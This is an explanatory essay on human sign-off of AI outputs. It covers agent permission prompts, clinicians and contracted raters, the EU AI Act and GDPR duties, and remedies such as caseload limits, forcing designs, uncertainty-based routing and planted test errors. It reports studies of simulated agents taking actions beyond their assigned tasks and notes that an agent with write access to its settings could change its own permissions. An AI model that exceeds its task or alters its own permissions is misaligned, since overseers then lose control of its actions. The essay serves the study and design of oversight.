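But while a developer can count approvals and interruptions, it may never learn that an approved change broke a customer's payroll three weeks later. The employer is more likely to know, and can also ask the reviewer why she approved the change, while the developer has to guess from her clicks. The two would learn more by sharing what they know, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

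Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer some redesigns. Anthropic's August announcement said that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, those using it submitted about 25% more code changes, and Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Customers benefit from this, and fewer pointless prompts may leave people with more attention for important ones. But these benefits also make an agent more attractive to buy, and a redesign that made users read more slowly might not. The reply shows that developers can improve human review, though Anthropic mainly used its measurements to replace it.

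### Clinicians who depend on the developer

Doctors who can't assess an AI system themselves may have to trust the company that built it. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about systems that predict outcomes or suggest treatments. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess such a system independently, so they relied on others, often its developers. They also relied on review boards and other institutions to approve the systems.

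Doctors routinely rely on specialists, for example to test the drugs they prescribe. Drugs go through a familiar series of trials, but one clinician complained that he could find no comparable guidelines for testing AI tools in clinical use. The clinicians also reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs.

The developers' information didn't always answer the clinicians' questions. Clinicians mainly wanted to know when a system applied to a patient and how much weight to give it, while the AI experts tended to focus on measures of overall performance. One expert thought most doctors assumed such a measure applied equally to all their patients. But a system could be 90% accurate overall and right for only 54% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of a hospital's cases, if it were right for 94% of the rest.

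Some clinicians tried to work out a system's limits for themselves. One said that if an 80-year-old patient seemed unusually fit, he would enter the age as 70 to see how the recommendation changed. This gives him some sense of how the system uses age, but it could also mislead him, because the system then gives advice for an average 70-year-old, who may differ from his patient in other ways. A developer could tell him whether this is a reasonable use, but he may have nobody to ask.

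Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and the original interviewers asked what information people wanted but didn't ask directly about support or responsibility. The results illustrate how a reviewer can depend on a developer she can't check, but they don't measure how many doctors are in that position. A hospital could reduce the problem by testing the system on its own patients, which the AI experts said clinicians wanted. This would also show how the system performed for the smaller group.

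### Raters who follow the developer's rules

Contracted raters may have very detailed instructions but little influence over their work. *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) describes people who rated the output of Google's AI models for GlobalLogic, a contractor. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones. One rater said her time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words.

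Halving the rater's time limit can cut her checking time by more than half, because she still has to read the answer. If reading takes two minutes, a 30-minute limit leaves 28 minutes for checking and a 15-minute limit leaves 13. For an answer with ten factual claims, her time per claim falls from 2.8 minutes to 1.3.

Google told the newspaper that its suppliers employ the raters, and that ratings are one of many pieces of information it uses to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models. This limited use of ratings is a fair reason not to treat each one as a sign-off. But Google's response leaves unclear whom a rater should approach if the timer is too short for the care the guidelines require. Her employer, GlobalLogic, may be able to change her hours, but the guidelines may be up to Google.

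The Guardian's account relies on interviews with raters who were willing to talk to a journalist, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. It describes conditions in 2025, which Google and GlobalLogic may have changed since. It can't show how common these complaints are among raters, or whether shorter time limits made the ratings worse.

An earlier study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), found a similar chain of authority at companies in Argentina and Bulgaria that labelled images to train AI systems. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang found that clients' instructions largely determined how workers interpreted the images, and that managers passed these instructions down and enforced them. A worker who thought a category made no sense usually still had to use it.

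Consistent instructions make raters' scores easier to combine because everyone uses the same definition of a helpful answer. But a rater who follows the instructions closely can also reproduce a mistake in them, and a developer that only checks whether raters agree with one another won't find it. For example, if the instructions reward a confident tone, raters could agree almost perfectly and all give high scores to answers that are confident but wrong.

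### Does the developer's role make review harder?

None of these studies compares the three arrangements directly. Dhanorkar and colleagues and Mingels and colleagues interviewed people about their own work, Mitchell and colleagues drew together earlier research, and Anthropic compared human approval with automated approval. Researchers could test the difference by giving similar reviewers the same cases, time and pay, and varying whether their instructions on what to check came from an employer or a product. Until someone does this, any claim that one arrangement produces better review is an inference.

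A developer might increase role conflict simply by becoming another role sender, because three role senders can disagree in three pairs and four can disagree in six. The product alone can also send conflicting messages. In Claude Code's sample prompt, the user reads that a command requires approval and sees an option to stop being asked. But an extra role sender doesn't have to create extra conflict. If the benefits agency's software blocked approval of a draft until the reviewer had opened the claim file, the developer would be supporting the auditor's demand against the team leader's target. The case for more conflict looks strongest for raters, because one organisation can demand accuracy while another enforces the time limit.

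The effect on role ambiguity probably depends on what is unclear. A developer can reduce ambiguity about the task. With a good permission prompt, the reviewer knows exactly which action she is approving and when it will happen, which is more than the officer learned from a manual with the instruction to "review" each draft. Raters may have even clearer instructions.

It is harder for a developer to make the reviewer's authority clear through a product, because settings from several people can apply at once. A Codex user's approval may not be final, and a Claude Code user may have forgotten a rule she saved months ago. A user also can't learn from either product whether her employer will support her if she delays a release to investigate a warning. The programmers' comments about having little control suggest that this ambiguity exists, but no one gave them the role questionnaire that psychologists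 use in other jobs.

Reviewers probably receive less support when their instructions come mainly from a product. The officer can at least ask her team leader for more time. A person who pays for an agent herself has documentation and perhaps a help desk, but no colleague to share the work. The Dutch clinicians had employers and still complained about limited support, so having an employer doesn't guarantee enough of it. The experiment in which doctors with shared responsibility were badly calibrated suggests that telling reviewers the developer shares responsibility isn't a substitute for support either.

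There is better evidence that a product makes it easier to disengage, because Anthropic recorded what users did. They could stop most prompts with one rule or a change of mode, and many did. The officer has no setting to stop the drafts, but she can approve them unread, so the difference may be mainly in how people disengage. Someone who turns off prompts may also be checking the finished work, like the programmer who read every line.

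Unlike a careless click, a change of setting leaves a clear record. An employer that keeps this record can see that nobody approved the agent's individual actions and can arrange another check before the work takes effect. The officer's agency gets no such warning from her eighty signatures. Raters usually can't turn off their tasks, so a tired rater who needs the money may keep submitting scores, and the developer may have trouble telling those scores from careful ones.

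## What does the law ask of the developer and of the employer?

If the benefits agency is in an EU country, the 2024 EU AI Act places duties on both the developer that built the officer's system and the agency that uses it. The duties that matter most for sign-off cover only "high-risk" AI systems, and a system's risk level depends mainly on its purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*, a vendor's guide, lists decisions on benefit eligibility among the high-risk uses, so the officer's system almost certainly qualifies. An agent that writes code or keeps a small firm's accounts usually doesn't, so these duties offer little help to most people who answer permission prompts.

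The agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. In draft guidelines, the European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose and so can't change its classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. An organisation can also take on the developer's duties, for example by putting its own brand on another company's high-risk system or creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). If the agency's own IT staff built a claims agent on top of a general-purpose model, the agency would probably have the developer's duties as well as the employer's.

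### Who owes the officer what

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Developers must enable the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument.

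The developer can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the officer's screen to block approval until she has opened the claim file, or tell her in the instructions to open it. A written instruction is cheaper for the developer, but easier for a busy officer to ignore.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their cases.

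| What the officer needs | Developer's duty (Article 14) | Agency's duty (Article 26) | What neither article specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Enable her to interpret the output correctly | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls them | Whether she must see the source of each figure |
| Skill | Enable her to understand the system's limits | Choose competent people and train them | Whether she must still decide some claims unaided |
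| Power to refuse | Enable her to override or reverse an output | Give her authority | Whether she may have to write a page to justify each refusal |
| Alertness | Enable her to stay aware of automation bias | Provide training and support | What share of errors she should catch |
| Time | None stated | "Necessary support", at most | How many drafts she may receive in a day |

Some failures are easy to assign to the developer or the employer. If the screen has no way to refuse a draft, the developer has probably breached Article 14. If the officer can refuse a draft but the team leader sends refused drafts out anyway, the agency hasn't given the officer real authority.

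Responsibility for automation bias is harder to assign because both organisations can cause it. A developer can encourage it with a persuasive explanation, and an employer can do so with an impossible target. The duty to make reviewers aware of the bias is also weak, since a reviewer may know about it and still follow a wrong recommendation.

The biggest gap is the workload of eighty drafts a day. A claimant's lawyer could argue that an officer with five minutes for a fifteen-minute check lacks the "necessary support". That reading seems sensible, because training and authority help little if the officer has no time to open the file. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures, and the agency would reply that this freedom covers staffing.

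The developer's instructions could strengthen the lawyer's case if they included the time a proper check takes. But a developer that wants to sell the system has little incentive to write this down, because it would show customers how many reviewers they need. It will probably say instead that a trained person should review each draft, which doesn't tell the officer how long a review should take.

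A trade union might do better. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. A union could try to negotiate a limit of 28 drafts a day, though this is an inference from a general provision that doesn't mention caseloads.

EU lawmakers were more precise about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must separately verify it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The law has no similar requirement for decisions about benefits claimants.

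The articles themselves leave a lot to the employer, as McClune (2026) argues in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*. But she goes too far in complaining that nobody says exactly how to do the overseer's job or how to enforce the requirement. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, and the Commission must issue guidelines on both articles.

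### The new dates

The agency doesn't have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems like the officer's, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, so guides that still give the August 2026 start are outdated. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

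The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The delay in standards matters for reviewers because a standard could define "effectively overseen" in terms an inspector can test.

Systems already in use before the duties start may get more time. If a public authority uses such a system, the system's developer and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly first, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The benefits agency could buy a system in 2027 and use it for almost three years before Article 26 required it to give the officer any support. A bank with an older system has no final deadline. Its duties begin only if the system's design changes significantly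 after the start date, though few AI systems stay the same for long.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Developers and employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A hospital whose staff attend training only to tick a box, as van Voorst's cardiologist described, would meet the new requirement more easily.

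### Signed by a person, but still automated

The agency already has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing support does.

An organisation can make such a decision automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

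If the officer examines the file and decides for herself, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing and Article 22 doesn't apply. This gives the agency a legal reason to add a reviewer, and a reviewer in name only would cost the least. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

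The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related tactic in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

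The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, people could lack legal protection, because Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, which hadn't refused the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

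The ruling didn't involve anyone who signed off drafts inside a single organisation, so applying it to the officer is an inference. The ruling still weakens the agency's argument that a decision can't count as automated if a person gives the final approval. If the officer approves drafts without opening the files, the system's assessment largely determines the outcome, much as SCHUFA's score did.

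The Court didn't say what percentage of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score, and a high approval rate alone wouldn't settle the matter. On an ordinary day, the officer could check 28 drafts properly and sign the other 52 unread. Although all 80 letters would carry the same signature, the 28 would be human decisions and the 52 would arguably be automated.

A claimant who suspects that hers was one of the 52 needs evidence of how the officer reviewed her case, but the agency holds that evidence. Even if she wins a fresh review by a person, the agency may send her case back to the same overloaded officer.

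Article 22 hasn't changed, but the Commission has proposed loosening it in a separate package on data law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that a company could justify an automated decision as "necessary" merely because it had designed its service around automation. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against such changes. The proposal concerns when automated decisions are allowed, so its main effect might be to let companies drop a nominal reviewer altogether.

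That proposal may already have failed. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that national governments appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22 from their draft. The governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), doesn't list Article 22 among the GDPR changes. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before talks can begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

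### What regulators mean by meaningful review

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight. The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so it is better read as practical advice. It states that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is acting on its own and to supervise it accordingly.

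One of its examples is close to the officer's job. A system that checks benefit claims should detect when, say, a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared, and refer the case to a person. This would help with problems the system can detect, but the officer would still have to find the rest.

England's 2020 exam grading also shows why authority matters. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used, so its members couldn't have stopped a wrong grade even with more time and better evidence.

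The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This standard is demanding because a diligent reviewer can make decisions worse. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants were on average less accurate than the AI they supervised, so their involvement wasn't meaningful by this definition. A court would probably find it easier to judge whether a reviewer had examined a case than whether she had improved the result.

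The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The police have a parallel rule, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), whose current wording took full effect in February 2026. Anyone applying it must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A police officer who simply adopts a risk score would therefore struggle to show that she made the decision herself.

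The ICO's draft guidance from March 2026 says human involvement must be active and not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final version was due later that year, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

The ICO also spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. It concluded that many employers using these tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described the tools as decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this is, but the finding shows that a regulator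 is willing to look beyond an employer's description of the reviewer's job.

### Can a review rule do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules like these can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found three main approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, insisting that officials keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

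Green argued that all three depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't. If so, requiring a reviewer doesn't protect the public, and it makes a faulty system easier to adopt because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person can then take the blame when something goes wrong, while the agency and the vendor avoid it.

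He proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that any planned human review works, and the public or its representatives would have to approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising. Under it, the benefits agency would have to test whether officers with five minutes per draft catch errors, and do so before sending the first real letter.

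The heart-sound trial and Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, both published since, support Green's doubts about reviewers. But they show people failing under particular conditions, and don't establish that a reviewer with enough time and evidence would also fail. The claim that review rules legitimise bad systems is harder to support. Green's survey covers what policies require, so we can't infer from it whether agencies would have adopted fewer faulty algorithms without those policies. Some agencies might have bought the same systems and employed no reviewers.

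His worry also applies more to some rules than to others. An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer, so it has a reason to exaggerate what that reviewer does. Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt the employer from the AI Act, because a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people approve its output.

The best reply to Green is that legal duties give people something to enforce. Article 26 requires the agency to give its officers training, authority and support, so an officer who received none of them can point to her employer's failure. Without the promise in their health plans, Cigna's patients in California would have had a weaker objection to a doctor who signed denials in bulk.

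Under the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also request documents about a high-risk system when they need them for their work. EU countries must set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". But each country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so the benefits agency may face weaker penalties than a bank.

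These powers depend on someone noticing a problem while the records still exist. Article 26 requires the agency to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If a claimant discovers after eight months that the system misread her payslip, the agency may already have deleted the logs.

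## What makes review work better?

Even if the law eventually entitles the benefits officer to support, her agency and the AI system's developer will have to work out which kind helps, and that depends on why she isn't checking. A screen that makes her stop and think won't help if she has too little time, and a shorter queue won't help if the software doesn't let her reject a draft.

The entries in this table are inferences from how each remedy works. The evidence for them varies a lot.

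| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | Habit, too many prompts | Small harmful steps may pass unseen | Mostly the developer |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Anchoring, lost practice | Much of the time the AI saves | Either |
| Source documents beside each claim | Checks that take too long | Building the display | Developer, using the employer's files |
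| Sending uncertain cases to people | Attention wasted on easy cases | Confident errors escape review | Both |
| Caseload limits | Overload | More staff or a backlog | Employer |
| Protected refusal | Fear of a penalty | More needless refusals | Employer, if the product allows refusal |
| A separate overseer | Conflicting duties | Another person's time | Employer |
| Planted errors | Unknown catch rate | Review time and possibly trust | Both |

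### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent that would otherwise ask for permission 200 times per claim could ask only where a mistake would be serious. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing tool that works this way. Its coding agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need the user's approval to write elsewhere in the home directory or to submit a computing job. One reason for the limit on writing is that an agent with free access to its own settings could change its permissions.

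*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers: routine actions run automatically, medium-risk actions produce a notification, and irreversible or costly ones wait for approval. It also suggests that the system could learn to stop asking about actions the user always approves. That seems risky, because a user who approves everything by habit would teach the system to stop asking about actions she had never read.

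Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

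One group reviewed all 18 actions. A second group reviewed only ten, which an AI model had picked out and which included all seven excessive ones. The second group approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group, so having eight fewer actions to review didn't make people more careful.

A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked 60%.

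The trial was only a mild test of fatigue, since participants took less than two and a half minutes on average to decide on all 18 actions. It counted any action outside the assigned task as "excessive", even if it was harmless, and some participants may have liked the idea of the lounge pass. Yan also recruited extra people for only the standing-rules group, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomized.

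The content of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless alone can still complete something the user has forbidden. It recommends restating what the user asked for and showing the combined consequence of the agent's steps. A reminder of the original task might have helped Yan's participants notice that nobody had asked for a lounge pass, but this is a guess.

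### Three gates in a research project

Larger decisions may give a reviewer more to object to. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than single actions. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person made only three decisions in each AI-assisted social science project: whether to pursue the research question, whether to accept the method for establishing cause and effect, and whether to publish.

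In the main experiment, 100 projects had these human gates and also used fixed code to process data and run the statistics. In another 100, the same language model did the whole project without human approval and wrote its own code. Three expert raters, who weren't told which group a project was in, found critical failures in 16% of the first group and 72% of the second.

The fixed code could also have prevented failures, so the result can't be credited to the gates alone. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects, 20 for each combination of gates and fixed code.

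| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 projects with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The gates may well have helped, but 80 projects were too few to establish that.

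The scoring also favoured the gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a project as a success if the person refused to publish the study because of a flaw. This is reasonable because gates are meant to stop bad work, but a person who refused everything would have had no failures. In the main experiment, 35% of projects with gates didn't meet the raters' standard for a credible method, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because people had stopped many of the others. Measured by the credibility of the method alone, the failure rate fell from 69% to 35%, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than the fall from 72% to 16% under the study's own scoring. The raters could also have guessed that a project had gates whenever its record ended in a refusal, because only projects with gates could end that way.

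Human sign-off worked in one project, where the AI system proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard test showed that they weren't. The AI reviewers at first played the problem down, but the person at the final review step refused to approve the study.

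Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at the gates, what they looked at, or whether someone else would have decided differently. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how well the gates would work if one person had to make eighty such decisions a day.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether forcing people to think before they accept advice makes them better at rejecting bad advice. They showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

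The ordinary designs showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers followed it under the ordinary designs and 48% under the forcing designs. Correct answers to these questions rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

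Across all the questions, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with ordinary designs, which wasn't a significant difference. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did a bit worse with it when the AI was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so judging first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

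Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which gives a developer a commercial reason to avoid the more protective version. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole task, including the replacement, these people's share of correct answers to the misleading questions rose from 2% to 11%. The others' share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could have been chance.

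Later tests have been less encouraging. Judging first didn't protect the participants in the heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

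People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The assumptions group had the highest average accuracy. But after adjusting for the task and participants' traits, Ghosh and colleagues found that its odds of a correct judgement were only 0.45 times those of the group with no exercise. If people with no exercise were right half the time, the assumptions group would be right about 31% of the time. Because the two accuracy analyses contradict each other, the experiment isn't a good reason to add such questions to a product.

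Requiring reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the AI's may also help little on some tasks, because few people accept the AI's errors anyway. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people judged guilt before or after receiving AI support. Only 25 of 150 people accepted the AI's one incorrect assessment.

If the benefits officer decided every claim unaided before seeing the AI's answer, she would lose much of the time the AI saves. She could instead decide two claims a day this way. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skills, even though they take longer. After the officer recorded her own decision, the software could also prompt her if the AI's answer differed from hers. Such prompts helped the doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment.

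### Evidence that is easy to check

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its output was easier than doing the task. The developer could therefore help the officer more by speeding up her checks than by giving her longer explanations.

If the software displayed the payslips beside the income figure and cut that comparison from three minutes to 30 seconds, she could do it for all eighty drafts in 40 minutes. The display would have to include every payslip in the file, so that her evidence didn't depend on the AI's selection. If the AI took the figure from the wrong payslip and showed her only that one, the numbers would match despite the error.

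### Which cases reach the reviewer

An agency that can't check everything might have people review only the cases where the AI seems uncertain. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) examined how much such a rule depends on the system's settings. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups with different instructions or output formats. Yorke then compared the results with human coders' labels.

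The rule flagged an answer for human review if a score extracted from the model's output fell below 0.99. All eight set-ups matched the human labels 68% to 70% of the time, but the rule flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up. If the officer's agency used such a rule, a change of settings could increase the drafts flagged for her from less than one a day to 33 at the same threshold.

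With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human labels, so reviewers would not have seen about 126 mismatched answers. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and reviewers would not have seen about 372 mismatched ones.

The cause may be technical, because Yorke took the score from one point in the output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also didn't observe any reviewers, so we don't know from this study whether people would have corrected the answers that reached them.

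Flagging cases where the set-ups disagree would also miss the mistakes they share. They disagreed on 291 questions, but on another 191 they all gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, though the human coders may have been wrong about some of these. The officer should therefore also receive a random sample of the cases in which the AI seems confident.

### Time and freedom to refuse

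Checking eighty drafts at 15 minutes each would take nearly three officers. If the agency can't hire that many, it could use the payslip display as a compromise. An officer who spent 40 minutes on income checks would still have time for 25 full checks. That seems better than doing 28 full checks and leaving 52 letters unexamined.

Only the agency can limit the officer's caseload, although the developer could say how long a proper check takes. The agency would also have to decide what happens to the drafts she doesn't reach. If they go out automatically at closing time, the claimants are no better protected, even though her name is no longer on their letters. The research on patent examiners gives good reason to expect more time to improve review, but the experiments on forcing didn't vary caseloads, so how much it would improve AI review is uncertain.

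The agency could make refusing a draft as easy as approving it by counting each refusal as a completed case and asking the reviewer for one line of explanation whether she approves or refuses. She may then refuse more correct drafts, so the agency also needs someone to decide the refused cases quickly.

An officer with a queue to clear has a reason not to find faults. A separate overseer with no target to meet could check a sample of the officer's decisions and watch for changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients.

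A second reviewer helps less if each relies on the other. If two people independently catch 60% of errors each, together they catch 84%. If both relax and catch only 40% each, together they catch 64%, hardly more than the 60% one careful person would catch. The overseer should therefore judge the sampled cases before learning what the officer decided.

### Planted errors

The agency won't know whether any of these changes worked unless it measures what share of errors its reviewers catch. It could do this routinely by mixing drafts with known errors in with the real ones, and using software to stop the planted drafts from reaching claimants.

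If the officer finds four of ten planted errors, her measured catch rate is 40%, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of long-run rates that fit the result, runs from 12% to 74%. If she finds 40 of 100, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%. At one planted error per working day, ten would take two weeks and 100 would take about five months. A team of ten officers would reach 100 in two weeks, so planting errors is much better for testing a team's working conditions than for ranking its members.

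The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as an income figure from the wrong payslip. The agency should also include drafts that it knows are correct, so that it can count how many of these officers wrongly reject. Officers who expect a test may check more carefully than usual, and the measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate in ordinary work. If the tests run permanently, though, the extra care is a benefit. The tests also make errors less rare: if 1% of real drafts are wrong, one planted error among eighty drafts more than doubles the share of faulty drafts an officer sees.

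Rechecking real decisions would avoid the deception but would take far longer. With a 1% error rate, the agency would have to recheck about 10,000 drafts to find 100 errors. At 15 minutes per draft, that would take 2,500 hours.

Errors planted to test reviewers can easily feel like surveillance. An officer who discovers that her manager has been adding false drafts to her queue may see this as a trap and start looking for planted errors instead of real ones. If a low score could keep her from being promoted, the test would also add to her strain.

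But the results could also protect her. If her team catches 70% of planted errors when it reviews 28 drafts a day and 30% when it reviews 80, she has strong evidence that the workload is causing the misses. Quick feedback on the errors she missed might also make her role clearer.

An opinion article in Business Today by a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India recommends giving reviewers practice cases with planted errors, and using data on reviewers to develop rather than punish them. The agency could follow this advice by announcing the tests, publishing only team results, and showing individual results only to the officer concerned. Comparing individual officers on a few cases would also be unreliable. An officer who finds seven of ten errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for a colleague who finds four.

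### Should automated checks replace routine approval?

Some developers would rather automate routine approvals than try to improve how people review them. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Yan's trial adds some evidence from outside Anthropic. The AI model flagged all seven excessive actions and let eight of the 11 necessary ones run without asking for human approval. People then approved nearly half of the excessive actions it had flagged. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions.

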